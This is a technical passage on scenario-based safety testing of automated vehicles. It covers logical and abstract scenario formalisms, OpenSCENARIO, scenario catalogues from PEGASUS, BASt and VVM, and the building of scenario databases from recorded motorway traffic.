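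The table also has no parameter for daylight, for the type of vehicle at the tail of the jam or for traffic in the other lanes, and its entry for stationary objects is empty, so no bridge pier can hide the jam. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, assumes that nobody can list all the relevant parameters and that a logical scenario therefore covers less than the functional scenario it is based on. This seems right, but the ranges can also include cases that the words exclude, as the stationary jam shows.

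### A box of values and a point inside it

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, put the two numerical levels into mathematical form. A logical scenario *L* has parameters α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>n</sub>, and each parameter α<sub>i</sub> has a set of permitted values *V*<sub>i</sub>. All the possible combinations form the space

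$$\mathcal{V}_L = V_1 \times V_2 \times \dots \times V_n \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n$$

When every *V*<sub>i</sub> is an interval, this space is a box with *n* dimensions. The jam example has ten dimensions, one of which is the ego vehicle's speed, from 80 to 130 km/h. A concrete scenario is one point *v* in the box, such as the one in the right-hand column of the table. Taking ten values for each of the ten parameters would give ten billion points, so testers need a method for choosing which ones to test.

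Like separate limits in an ODD, the ranges of a box ignore how parameters interact. To avoid hitting the jam by braking alone, the ego vehicle has to slow down by at least

$$a = \frac{(v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{jam}})^2}{2d}$$

where *d* is its distance from the last vehicle and the jam keeps a constant speed. In the concrete scenario this comes to 0.9 m/s², which is gentle braking. In the worst corner of the box, at 130 km/h and 50 m from a stationary jam, it is 13 m/s². The wet road from the stopping-distance example allows about 3.9 m/s². If a program drew the two speeds and the distance evenly from their ranges, roughly one run in seven would start in a position from which no system could brake in time. Most of these runs say little about the highway chauffeur, because a working system would have started to brake much earlier.

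Menzel and colleagues' definition lets engineers add relations between parameters, either as conditions (an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes) or as correlations (such as between lane width and curve radius). A condition on speed and distance would remove the hopeless starts from the jam example. Another could account for the speed limit, since 130 km/h is legal only before the ego vehicle reaches the sign.

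Logical scenarios can also include probability distributions, which record how often each parameter value occurs in real traffic. Engineers can give each parameter its own distribution or define a joint distribution for all of them. A joint distribution is much harder to obtain, but only it can represent relationships between parameters, such as people driving more slowly in heavy rain.

### From a concrete scenario to a test case

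The ten values describe only the situation the highway chauffeur will face, so Menzel and colleagues turn a concrete scenario into a test case by adding the expected behaviour and the test infrastructure, such as a particular simulator or proving ground. For the traffic jam, the highway chauffeur might be expected to slow to the jam's speed or change lanes without touching another vehicle, and pass/fail criteria would make this measurable.

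ISO 26262 requires a test case specification to contain six items. A concrete scenario supplies two of them, the environmental conditions and the input data over time. The tester adds an identification number, a reference to the work product under test, the system's configuration, and the expected behaviour with its acceptable variations.

Neurohr and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 21448 uses logical scenarios in the test phase, whereas Menzel and colleagues use concrete ones. A supplier who reports having tested "the traffic jam scenario" might therefore mean a single set of parameter values or whole ranges of them.

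### Constraints instead of parameters

Parameter ranges suit motorways because a few positions and speeds describe most of what happens there. At an urban junction, a scenario often has to capture how events depend on each other. For example, a cyclist swerves because a car door opens, and the van behind brakes because of the cyclist. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues defined the abstract scenario for such cases in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2021), as part of VVM's work on urban traffic. An abstract scenario is a formal description of the relations that have to hold, especially causal ones, and sits between the functional and logical levels.

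A logical scenario is imperative, in that it sets the starting values and specifies what the simulated vehicles do. An abstract scenario is declarative, so any course of events that meets its conditions counts as an instance. It might require only that the ego vehicle begins behind a slower traffic jam in the same lane. If the author also requires the ego vehicle to end up behind the jam at the jam's speed, the scenario no longer includes the crashes that testers are looking for.

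Researchers had used declarative descriptions of traffic for a decade before the descriptions got this name. One group used a logic from 2011 to prove that motorway manoeuvres are safe, and in 2017 another group published Traffic Sequence Charts, which express formulas as pictures of vehicles on a road. By 2021 the logical and abstract approaches had developed largely in parallel, and it was unclear what one could do that the other could not.

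### Conditions before the run and the trajectory after it

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this question in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*. They first had to resolve an ambiguity in the 2018 definition of a concrete scenario, which does not specify whether the single values fix only the starting conditions or the entire course of events.

They reserve "concrete scenario" for the entire course. Formally it is a map

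$$C: T \to \mathcal{S}$$

that assigns a scene from the set of scenes $\mathcal{S}$ to every time in the period *T*. It has to be piecewise continuous, so vehicles cannot jump about at will. Such a map exists only after somebody has run the simulation or recorded the traffic.

Before the run, a tester has a starting scene and has yet to decide which models will move the vehicles. A deterministic model φ takes a scene and an elapsed time and returns the resulting scene. It has to satisfy

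$$\varphi(0, S) = S \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(t_2, \varphi(t_1, S)) = \varphi(t_1 + t_2, S)$$

so that running it for three seconds and then for two gives the same result as running it for five. Neurohr and colleagues call the starting conditions without fixed models an "attribute-level concrete scenario", a term they take from the OpenSCENARIO standard. Once the tester chooses the models, exactly one trajectory follows.

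The right-hand column of the traffic jam table is of this type. One version of the highway chauffeur might start braking at 190 m and another at 90 m, which gives two trajectories from the same ten values. Testers want this, because a scenario that fixed the ego vehicle's trajectory would leave nothing to test. But the values alone do not make a test repeatable, so the tester also has to record the driving software, the vehicle model and the behaviour of the other traffic.

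A logical scenario then assigns one set of starting conditions and model settings to each point in its parameter space. An abstract scenario consists of a formula λ, which contains the scenario's constraints, and a world model ω<sub>1</sub> to ω<sub>n</sub>, which describes how the road users can behave at all. Its instances are all the concrete scenarios that satisfy everything at once:

$$\mathcal{C}(A) = \mathcal{C}(\lambda \wedge \omega_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \omega_n)$$

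The formula must use a temporal logic, which can express statements such as "eventually the car stops". The new definition omits the 2021 definition's "complex relations", which the researchers now considered too vague.

### What each can express, and at what length

Neurohr and colleagues compare abstract and logical scenarios in three theorems, for which they give proof sketches. The first is that some abstract scenarios have no logical equivalent. They imagine a logic in which events can branch in two at every instant of continuous time. Each path through these branches corresponds to a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every real number, and there are more such functions than real numbers. A logical scenario has finitely many real parameters, so it can produce no more concrete scenarios than there are real numbers. In discrete time, the argument fails and the difference disappears.

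This sketch fits poorly with the paper's own definitions. Nearly all of those functions switch between 0 and 1 too often to be piecewise continuous, so they do not qualify as concrete scenarios. There are only as many qualifying functions as real numbers, so the counting argument no longer shows that the two formalisms differ in expressiveness. This problem matters little, because the researchers expect both to be equally expressive for practical purposes.

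The second theorem shows the other direction, that a suitable logic can express every logical scenario. In the proof, the tree branches once, at the start, into one branch for each combination of parameter values. Each branch then follows the deterministic model.

The third theorem concerns the length of a scenario's description. In a logic where a scenario of *n* steps can go one of two ways at each step, the formula "true", which excludes nothing, describes 2<sup>n</sup> concrete scenarios. A deterministic model follows only one branch for given parameter values, so a logical scenario needs either 2<sup>n</sup> models or one model with a parameter that can take 2<sup>n</sup> values. The size of the formula's advantage depends on how length is measured. Neurohr and colleagues count the points in the parameter space, but an engineer could cover the same space with *n* yes-or-no parameters,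 which takes *n* lines rather than 2<sup>n</sup>.

Their worked example is more convincing. On a country road with one lane in each direction, *n* red cars are stuck behind a tractor that is doing at most 40 km/h, and *m* blue cars are coming the other way. At the end the red cars are in front of the tractor and the blue cars have passed it. The abstract scenario constrains only the beginning and the end. The red cars can overtake in *n*! different orders and end up in *n*! different orders, and the blue cars can pass between the overtaking manoeuvres in a number of ways given by the binomial coefficient. Together this makes at least

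$$(n!)^2 \binom{m+n}{n}$$

possibilities, before anyone varies a speed or a distance. Three red and two blue cars give 360, and five of each give more than 3.6 million. To write this as a logical scenario, an engineer would have to build models that can carry out every one of these sequences and parameters that select among them. A cheap substitute would be a single parameter for how aggressively the red cars drive, which might cover some of the possibilities.

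Leaving so much open has drawbacks, however. "At most 40 km/h" also permits a tractor that stops or reverses, and the people writing an abstract scenario may discover such cases only when a tool generates them. Whoever generates test runs also still has to choose among the 360 possibilities.

### Sampling and monitoring

To get runs from a logical scenario, a program draws a value for each parameter and starts the simulation. Neurohr and colleagues report that it usually takes seconds to generate thousands of sets of starting conditions. For an abstract scenario, the program has to find a course of events that satisfies all the constraints, usually with a constraint solver. In some logics this problem is undecidable, which means that no program can solve it in every case, so toolmakers use simpler ones. A program can also draw scenes at random and discard those that break a constraint, but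 it may never find a valid one. A fair comparison also has to include the simulation time for the logical scenario, since the solver produces a finished trajectory, while drawing values produces only the starting conditions.

Monitoring reverses the task, so the software has to decide whether a given recording shows the scenario, for example whether ten seconds of motorway driving include an approach to a traffic jam. With an abstract scenario, it checks the recording against the formula. In a standard temporal logic, this is much easier than finding out whether any recording could satisfy the formula. The advantage can disappear if the recording is still running and the answer has to hold for every possible continuation. Some monitors can therefore also return "unknown".

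With a logical scenario, the software has to work out the parameter values from the recorded data. This is trivial for a car modelled as moving at a constant speed *x* between 1 and 3. If its recorded position at time *t* is 2*t*, then *x* is 2. When the model is unknown, as it is for human drivers, the problem can be as hard as solving a non-linear partial differential equation.

| | Logical scenario | Abstract scenario |
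|---|---|---|
| Usual source | Recorded traffic | Expert knowledge, such as traffic rules |
| What can vary | The listed parameters | Everything the constraints leave open |
| Generating runs | Easier | Harder |
| Recognising the scenario in recordings | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Logical reasoning, such as finding contradictions | Unsuitable | Suitable |

The logical form seems the better choice for generating tests of the highway chauffeur, because ten parameters describe the approach to a jam fairly well and motorway recordings can supply their ranges. The abstract form would still be useful for finding such approaches in the recordings.

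### OpenSCENARIO XML and DSL

Engineers exchange scenarios mainly in OpenSCENARIO, which began as a format for concrete scenarios. The simulation company VIRES promoted it within PEGASUS, and ASAM took it over in March 2020. Version 1.1 added logical scenarios. A second language, OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language), followed in 2022 with a strong focus on abstract scenarios. ASAM then decided to develop the two as separate standards, with no plan to merge them (ASAM, 2024). The current versions, OpenSCENARIO XML 1.4.0 (the original format) and OpenSCENARIO DSL 2.2.0, both date from spring 2026.

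| Level | Traffic jam example | OpenSCENARIO |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | Neither |
| Abstract | Ego vehicle behind a slower jam, on any three-lane road | DSL |
| Logical | Ten ranges | XML from version 1.1; DSL |
| Concrete | Ten values | XML; DSL |

An XML file is a storyboard of triggers and actions, for instance "when the ego vehicle is 200 m away, the last vehicle slows to 30 km/h". In DSL, the author writes constraints. Slightly simplified, the traffic jam could look like this:

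```
scenario approach_jam:
    motorway: road with:
        keep(it.min_lanes >= 3)
    ego: vehicle
    tail: vehicle
    do parallel:
        tail.drive() with:
            along(motorway)
            speed([0kph..30kph])
        ego.drive() with:
            along(motorway)
            lane(same_as: tail, at: start)
            position(distance: [50m..300m], behind: tail, at: start)
            speed([80kph..130kph], at: start)
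```

The code doesn't specify a map, so a tool can place the jam on any road with at least three lanes. Both people and software can read the code, which reduces the conflict that led Menzel and colleagues to separate the levels. According to Gamage and Gamage (2026) in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, a DSL scenario typically takes 20 to 50 lines, compared with 150 to 300 in XML.

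Most simulators read XML, while support for DSL is still limited. Gamage and Gamage wrote a compiler that translates DSL into commands for CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. Generating varied runs from an abstract scenario requires more than a compiler. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first open-source tool for this purpose. It translates the DSL code into a planning problem, and a solver finds a rough sequence of manoeuvres. A motion planner turns the sequence into drivable trajectories, and a monitor checks whether the result still satisfies the original description. This takes minutes per scenario. The tool also assumes that all vehicles start from a standstill, so the ego vehicle in the jam example would need a long run-up before the scenario itself could begin.

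ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, a chapter of the DSL standard, states that no finite set of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because a map has endless possible locations and speeds. This appears to contradict the finding that both are equally expressive in practice. A single range already contains infinitely many values, but ASAM defines a logical scenario purely by its ranges, which cannot express how the values depend on each other. The 2018 definition also permits relations between parameters, so the difference in expressiveness is much smaller.

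### Relations that the format leaves out

Engineers have mostly used the narrower version. Neurohr and colleagues write that practitioners did not take up relations between parameter ranges, but slightly overstate the case in adding that these relations therefore never entered the standard. According to ASAM's *Class ValueConstraint*, an XML author can limit one parameter by reference to another or to an expression, so a rule could tie the ego vehicle's maximum speed to its distance from the jam. But according to ASAM's *Class ValueConstraintGroup*, such rules only determine whether a simulation may start. They can block the one draw in seven that no system could survive, but they do not help a program draw better values.

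ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file* describes how to vary a scenario's parameter values in XML. A scenario writer can list the values, step through a range or assign a probability distribution, such as a normal distribution or a histogram. Each of the standard's probability distributions applies to one parameter and is independent of the others.

Suppose it rains heavily during 5% of approaches to a jam and the car exceeds 120 km/h in 20% of them. Independent draws combine the two in 1% of the runs. If people slow down in heavy rain, the true share is lower, and the tests exaggerate the danger. But if spray hides the jam until the car is close, heavy rain and short distances occur together more often than in independent draws, and the tests make the road look safer than it is. Both errors can occur even if each parameter's distribution matches the recorded traffic perfectly.

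The format lets an author work around this by listing complete sets of values that belong together. A separate program can draw realistic combinations and write them into the file. *Generation of Concrete Parameters from Logical Urban Driving Scenarios*, by Glasmacher, Weber and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University, describes work on such a program, which uses networks of causes and constraints. But the file then contains only a list of points, and a company that receives it can no longer see the ranges or the rule used to choose them.

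DSL can express dependencies directly, but scenario writers still have to think of them. In ASAM's example of a concrete scenario, a car accelerates from rest to 60 km/h over 200 m in 24 seconds, which matches constant acceleration. In the logical version, the values vary separately, so a program could draw a final speed of 40 km/h and a distance of 325 m. A car that accelerates evenly from rest to 40 km/h covers only 133 m in 24 seconds. ASAM warns that the ranges may contain physically impossible combinations.

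ASAM (2026) notes that different simulators will not necessarily produce the same outcome from one XML file. This is to be expected under the 2025 definitions, even when every value is fixed and consistent, because the file contains the starting conditions and instructions, and each simulator adds its own models of tyres, brakes and drivers. A car that stops just short of the jam in one simulator may hit it in another.

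## Deciding which kinds of scenario belong in the catalogue

Engineers who have described the approach to the traffic jam precisely still need to know which other scenarios to write. For this they need a scenario catalogue, a list of the scenario classes that the tests should cover. Each class has to be broad enough to keep the list short, and narrow enough that passing some of its tests is evidence about the rest. When experts draw up the list from experience, the classes tend to overlap and nobody can see what is missing. PEGASUS and the work around it produced more systematic ways to choose the classes.

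### Classes from possible collisions

To decide which kinds of scenario to include, PEGASUS started from the collision that the car under test (the ego vehicle) has to avoid. Weber, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) describe this scheme and build on it in *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn*, a report for the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). The scheme centres on the challenger, the object that the ego vehicle would hit if it did not change course or speed. The challenger need not be at fault, and it can be something other than a vehicle, such as lost cargo on the road.

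Each class combines the part of the ego vehicle the challenger would strike (front, side or rear) with the challenger's starting position (directly ahead, directly behind, on either side, or at one of the four diagonals). Counting left and right as the same leaves five starting positions and so 15 combinations, some of which are redundant.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives straight ahead at constant speed and its front hits another vehicle, the challenger. The challenger's starting position then gives three classes of scenario. A challenger that starts directly ahead must be slower, like the last vehicle in a traffic jam. One that starts diagonally ahead moves into the ego vehicle's lane at a lower speed, which is the ordinary cut-in. One that starts beside the ego vehicle has to get ahead first, then move over and slow down. A challenger from further back has to pass through the position beside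 the ego vehicle before it can do the same, so it needs no class of its own.

Rear impacts mirror front impacts and also give three. In a side impact, the challenger can move straight across, drop back from diagonally ahead or catch up from diagonally behind. A vehicle directly ahead or behind must first leave the lane, which puts it on a diagonal. The total is nine classes:

| Impact | Starts in the same lane | Starts diagonally | Starts alongside |
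|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Slower vehicle or jam ahead | Slower vehicle cuts in | Vehicle passes, cuts in and slows down |
| Side | – | Vehicle drops back and moves over; vehicle catches up and moves over | Vehicle moves straight over |
| Rear | Faster vehicle behind | Faster vehicle moves in behind | Vehicle drops back, moves in behind and speeds up |

Each class of scenario ends in a hypothetical crash of a known type, so testers can use accident statistics to judge how often such crashes happen and how serious they are. The classes don't match the statistics exactly. For example, if a car swerves to avoid a traffic jam and hits a truck in the next lane, the collision counts as a different type of crash than if the car had hit the jam.

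Other road users can make a given collision easier or harder to avoid, but describing each of them fully would add several parameters per vehicle to a space already too large to test exhaustively. The scheme therefore describes only the challenger in detail and gives the others simpler roles.

An action constraint is an object that the ego vehicle would hit only if it reacted to the challenger in the wrong way. It can be ahead, behind or to the side. A row of vehicles can block the neighbouring lane completely or leave a usable gap. When there is a gap, testers specify its size and position instead of the behaviour of every vehicle around it. At the tail of the jam, a car close behind makes hard braking risky, and a column of trucks on the right rules out swerving that way.

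A dynamic occlusion hides the challenger for part of the scenario. For example, a van ahead of the ego vehicle may change lanes at the last moment and reveal a stationary traffic jam. This "cut-out" is classed as a slower vehicle ahead plus an occlusion. An object counts as an occlusion if, in two dimensions, it blocks the line from the ego vehicle to the challenger's outline. A radar may still detect the hidden vehicle through reflections, but the scenario description deliberately leaves these out so that it suits any set of sensors. The test itself has to reproduce the reflections.

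Including the causal chain behind another vehicle's manoeuvre can make a scenario easier. For example, a car closing fast on a traffic jam in the next lane may swerve into the ego vehicle's lane and become the challenger. A system that can see both the car and the jam has a chance to slow down early. If testers leave out the jam, they remove this warning and cannot tell a system that anticipates the swerve from one that only reacts to it.

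The PEGASUS scheme leaves out crashes that involve only one vehicle, such as a skid on the wet bend. SAKURA, a Japanese project that Weber and colleagues also review, has a separate category for these cases, in which the system perceives the road and steers correctly but the car does not respond as intended. Its other two categories are perception failures and traffic disturbances, the latter with 32 scenarios. The PEGASUS scheme also does not specify how to combine several challengers. Testers can classify each one separately, but the ego vehicle faces a very different situation when two vehicles cut in together than when they cut in three seconds apart.

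The original nine classes also cover only cases where the ego vehicle stays in its lane. Weber and colleagues extended them to lane changes by recording where the challenger is relative to the target lane. When the ego vehicle moves left, the challenger may already be in the target lane, enter it from the far side, come across from the right, or start in the ego vehicle's lane and change lanes at the same time.

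### Classes from a vocabulary

Another way is to describe what exists on a motorway and have software combine these elements into scenarios. Bagschik and colleagues, who had earlier used an ontology to create scenes, did this for motorways in 2018. According to Weber and colleagues, Bagschik's ontology covers the first five layers of the six-layer model. The software takes a standard motorway cross-section, divides a stretch of road into cells, places vehicles in some of them and gives each vehicle one of nine manoeuvres. Each valid combination is a functional scenario.

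Each cell can be empty or contain a vehicle performing one of nine manoeuvres, so it has ten possible states. Four cells therefore give 10,000 combinations and eight give 100 million, before the ontology's rules remove impossible ones such as a left lane change from the leftmost lane. Weber and colleagues report that Menzel and colleagues combined positions and manoeuvres to obtain a finite catalogue of more than 10,000 scenarios.

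This approach helps because experts cannot work through enough combinations to explore an open world exhaustively, as Neurohr and colleagues pointed out in 2020. It also makes gaps easier to look for, because a reviewer can check a manageable vocabulary instead of thousands of scenarios. But if the vocabulary does not include lost cargo, none of the generated scenarios will include it either.

The software also does not distinguish dangerous scenarios from harmless ones. The approach to the jam would appear many times, with the neighbouring vehicles behaving differently each time, among thousands of scenarios in which cars follow each other without incident. This ontology does not designate an ego vehicle. Testers can choose one of the cars for the role, but if their system brakes earlier than the scenario's author expected, the planned events may never happen.

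Software can also look for classes of scenario in recordings without a predefined vocabulary. Weber and colleagues describe one such study of city traffic, which sorted encounters between pairs of vehicles into ten groups by similarity. Such groups can cover all the data, but a person still has to interpret each one, and events missing from the recordings cannot form a group.

### Building blocks for a whole journey

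In their work for BASt, Weber and colleagues wanted scenario classes that cover an entire motorway journey, including the uneventful hours, without overlapping. Existing lists did not meet these requirements. Overtaking, for example, contains two lane changes, so a list with both "overtaking" and "lane change" covers the same seconds twice. The researchers therefore defined small building blocks and combined them into longer events.

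The first kind of block is a driving state, such as free driving, following, approaching or standing still. The second is a transition, during which it is unclear which vehicle determines the ego vehicle's speed, for example because another car is entering the ego lane. The ego vehicle is always in exactly one state or transition. Interactions that do not directly determine its speed, such as passing another car or having one close behind, can occur during either.

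| Event | Sequence of blocks |
|---|---|
| Overtaking | Driving state → lane change left → driving state while passing → lane change right |
| Cut-in that needs a reaction | Driving state → vehicle enters lane ahead → approaching |
| Harmless cut-in | Free driving or following → vehicle enters lane ahead → following |
| Cut-out | Following or approaching → vehicle ahead leaves lane → approaching |
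| Jam in one lane | Approaching a jam → lane change → free driving |
| Jam in several lanes | Approaching a jam → lane change → approaching or following a jam |

Approaching a traffic jam is a separate class. It includes approaching a stationary vehicle at the end of the queue, which would otherwise count as a static object, because the tail of a jam alternates between standing still and creeping. A jam at 0 km/h and one at 30 km/h therefore belong to the same class. Following and approaching are separate classes because analysts need the time gap to the vehicle ahead for following and the time to collision for approaching.

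Ten complicating factors, such as poor lane markings, low grip, a bend or restricted visibility, cover conditions that vehicle movements don't describe, but they cannot create a scenario on their own. The bridge pier that hides the jam can be included among these factors, whereas a dynamic occlusion in the PEGASUS scheme has to be a moving object or one that the ego vehicle passes on its way to the challenger.

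Weber and colleagues checked the catalogue in two ways. At a workshop, international experts found the derivation understandable but identified additional scenarios, such as another vehicle overtaking within the ego vehicle's lane. The researchers then wrote software to find the blocks in highD, a set of drone recordings covering 110,000 vehicles and 44,500 km of driving on German motorways. The software found more than 600,000 base scenarios, as well as borderline cases that led the researchers to expand the catalogue.

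The result shows that software can sort ordinary motorway traffic into these classes. It is weak evidence that the classes cover rare events, because the average distance between fatal motorway accidents is more than 10,000 times the total distance driven in the recordings. Each vehicle also appears for only about 400 m on average, so many longer manoeuvres are incomplete. Weber and colleagues do not claim that their list is final. They write that nobody can know all the relevant scenarios in advance once a scenario may contain any number of vehicles, and they designed the catalogue so that others can extend it.

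### From a danger to a scenario class

Road users at an urban junction come from every direction, so a list of motorway movements is little help. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021) knew of no commonly accepted method for finding a city's unknown unsafe scenarios, meaning those that the system would handle dangerously but nobody has yet identified. They recommend combining data with expert knowledge, since recordings may cover the range of traffic better, while experts can think of events too rare to appear in recordings.

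VVM's criticality analysis combines the two. Neurohr and colleagues presented it in 2021 as a way to map an infinite-dimensional domain onto a finite, manageable set of results. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved in a traffic situation if it continues. Criticality rises as people have fewer ways to avoid harm. A criticality phenomenon is a factor, or combination of factors, associated with higher criticality. Occlusion is one of the project's examples, and the occluded pedestrian is a special case of it.

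Analysts first have to identify the phenomenon from expert knowledge, accident records or traffic recordings, then define it formally enough for software to find it. They might define a pedestrian as occluded if an object blocks the straight line between them and an approaching car. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* applied such definitions to traffic recorded at four intersections and found 114,922 instances of various phenomena. Depending on the intersection, there were about 1.0 to 1.6 occlusions per road user in each scene, so an occlusion can hardly be very dangerous on its own.

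Next, the analysts estimate how strongly the phenomenon is associated with danger. They choose a criticality metric, which measures how close a scenario came to a collision, and compare scenarios with and without the phenomenon. If the association is too weak, they can broaden the definition, narrow it or drop the phenomenon. Narrowing the definition makes sense for occlusion, since a hidden pedestrian walking away from the road is in no danger from the car.

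The ontology study has a figure that supports this. For pairs of cars and pedestrians, it measured how closely occlusion goes together with crossing paths, using the phi coefficient:

$$\Phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

Here *n*<sub>11</sub> is the number of pairs with both features, *n*<sub>00</sub> the number with neither, and the other two are the numbers with only one. A value of 1 or −1 means a perfect association and 0 means none. The result was 0.04. Whether a pedestrian is hidden is therefore almost unrelated to whether the paths cross, and a count of hidden pedestrians is a poor substitute for a count of endangered ones. The phenomenon worth pursuing is the combination of a hidden pedestrian and crossing paths.

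Even a strong association can mislead. Near a school there may be more parked vans and also more children running into the road, so accidents could be more common near vans that hide nobody. The analysts therefore propose a causal explanation. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) bases this step on the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The explanation is a graph

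$$CR = (P, E), \quad E \subseteq P \times P$$

in which the nodes *P* are variables described by statements about the scenario and the arrows *E* are causal links. No path along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. For the pedestrian, a chain of arrows could run from the parked van to the blocked view, then to late detection, too little time to brake and higher criticality. The school would have one arrow to the vans and another to the children. Before drawing a new graph, the analysts check whether an existing one, perhaps for occluded vehicles, already explains the phenomenon.

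They then test the explanation on data or in simulation. A simulator can run the same pedestrian and the same car twice, once with the van and once without, which removes the influence of the school. Suppose the car and the pedestrian would reach the same point *T* seconds after the car first has a clear view. If the car starts braking after a delay *t*<sub>r</sub>, then to stop in time it needs a deceleration of

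$$a = \frac{v}{2(T - t_r)}$$

At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay before braking, a car with a clear view three seconds ahead can stop by braking moderately, at 2.8 m/s². If the van shortens that view to one second, the car needs to brake at 13.9 m/s², far more than its tyres can deliver even on a dry road. If the tests contradicted the graph, the analysts would revise or replace the graph but keep the phenomenon, because its association with danger would still need an explanation.

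The last step is abstraction. The causal chain is the same whether a van, a bus or a hedge blocks the view, so the scenario class does not specify the object. It requires only that something hides a pedestrian from the ego vehicle until late and that their paths cross. Engineers can generate many concrete scenarios from this class, and a scenario database can hold recorded examples of it. The motorway pier that hides the jam would belong to the corresponding class for occluded vehicles.

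The formula also implies a remedy, since halving the speed halves the braking required. VVM also wanted to derive such "safety principles" from the causal graphs, but according to Neurohr and colleagues this work stayed theoretical because the project lacked the capacity to carry it out. The analysts repeat the procedure for each phenomenon in turn. According to the VVM presentation *Criticality Analysis* (Neurohr, 2021), the procedure has converged when the causal graphs explain every phenomenon in the data.

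### Whether a finite list can cover an open world

A finite list can certainly be complete if its classes are broad enough. Formally, classes *K*<sub>1</sub> to *K*<sub>n</sub> form a partition of all scenarios $\mathcal{S}$ when

$$K_1 \cup \dots \cup K_n = \mathcal{S} \quad \text{and} \quad K_i \cap K_j = \emptyset \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

As long as the scheme's assumptions hold, the nine PEGASUS classes cover every two-party collision by definition, so more driving will not reveal one that falls outside them. Seen from above, anything that hits a car travelling straight ahead must hit its front, side or rear, and must have approached from some position around it. Adding the class "everything else" to any list of non-overlapping classes makes it complete for the same kind of reason, though more trivially.

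The drawback is that very different events fall into the same class. A truck at 80 km/h, a traffic jam in the rain, a mattress on the road and a wrong-way driver can all be challengers directly ahead, but a car that brakes perfectly for the truck may fail to detect the mattress.

Testers can split the classes further without losing completeness. If each of BASt's ten complicating factors is either present or absent, the nine classes become 9 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 9,216, and every collision the scheme covers still belongs to exactly one of them. But suppose the last vehicle in the jam is an empty timber truck with so much ground clearance that the sensors' line of sight passes underneath it. This event belongs to the class for a slower vehicle ahead, but if nobody has thought of ground clearance, no test will vary it. Testers may then mark the class as covered without noticing that a factor is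 missing.

A list of specific dangers, such as VVM's, by contrast, directs testers to the occluded pedestrian but is not built in a way that guarantees it includes dangers nobody has yet identified. It can also go out of date. Neurohr and colleagues warned in 2020 that a set of classes that is complete when experts draw it up may be incomplete by the time the car is on the road, because of new kinds of vehicle, new rules, or changes in how people drive around automated cars. They also noted that a complete classification does not by itself reduce testing effort; testers save work only where they can justify leaving a class out.

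VVM's answer rests on two assumptions stated by Neurohr and colleagues. The first is that the number of relevant criticality phenomena is limited and manageable. The second is that these phenomena leave traces in a growing body of information, which would eventually make the list of them complete. Neurohr and colleagues consider their evidence for both assumptions inconclusive, and limit it to Level 4 and 5 passenger cars that use cameras, radar and lidar in German cities.

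The second assumption seems more doubtful for some phenomena than for others. Accident databases contain plenty of collisions with hidden pedestrians because human drivers have always had them, but a surface that confuses only lidar doesn't cause accidents between human drivers. VVM treats phenomena that arise from sensors as a separate group, but data on them will remain scarce until many automated cars are on the road.

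Galbas and colleagues aim for a description of the ODD that is "sufficiently complete" rather than complete, made up of a minimal set of non-overlapping "core scenarios" that represent the system's uses and hazards. They state that VVM has a formal proof that it can generate such a description, but their position paper does not include the proof. As a further check, engineers compare the core scenarios with real traffic to look for previously unknown scenarios.

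This check is the stronger part of their answer because it can fail, but it can fail only if the classes are specific. With nine broad classes, software could assign every recorded near-collision, including the timber truck, to one of them and report nothing new. Neurohr's convergence test is more demanding, since a recording that fits a class can still contain a danger that no causal graph explains. Neither check can find an event that is not yet in the data, although statistical methods can estimate how much is missing.

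Even a complete list of dangerous factors would still leave their combinations to be tested. A hundred factors, each present or absent, form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations in total. Galbas and colleagues concede that testing them all would easily exceed any realistic budget. They describe these edge cases as "individually improbable but collectively relevant" and leave it to future research to find an efficient way to generate evidence about them.

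## Filling a scenario database from recorded traffic

To write tests for a scenario class such as "slower vehicle cuts in", engineers need to know how fast the vehicles travel, how much space is between them and how often such a cut-in happens. PEGASUS took these figures largely from recorded traffic. The engineering company fka in Aachen developed the project's database with ika, the Institute for Automotive Engineering at RWTH Aachen University. Pütz and colleagues at the two organisations wanted the database to supply test specifications rather than archive recordings, so they gave it a processing chain of seven steps.

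### From raw recording to test specification

Suppose a test car is driving at 100 km/h in the middle lane of the motorway. The right-hand lane is slowing because of the traffic jam ahead, and a car travelling at 80 km/h in that lane moves over in front of the test car. The gap is 35 m when the other car starts to drift sideways and 25 m when it crosses the lane marking 1.8 seconds later.

First, the company that owns the recording converts it to the common format, because each company uses its own signal names and coordinates. fka defined a minimal data set that specifies the file type, the unit of each signal and the numbering of detected vehicles, and requires positions relative to the rear axle. Continental Teves had a VW Passat with sensors on all sides that measured from the front axle, so the company wrote a converter. Without it, everything ahead would have seemed closer by the wheelbase,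 about 2.8 m, and a 25 m gap would have entered the database as 22 m.

The second step is to index the file, check that it complies with the format and set user rights, so that a company can decide who sees its data. Continental's converter also checked that the signals' time stamps were complete and matched each other. At fka's request, Continental added front-camera video for checking results, after making number plates illegible.

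Next, software calculates signals that the sensors did not measure directly. Two common ones are

$$\text{time headway} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}}} \qquad \text{time to collision} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{ego}} - v_{\text{ch}}}$$

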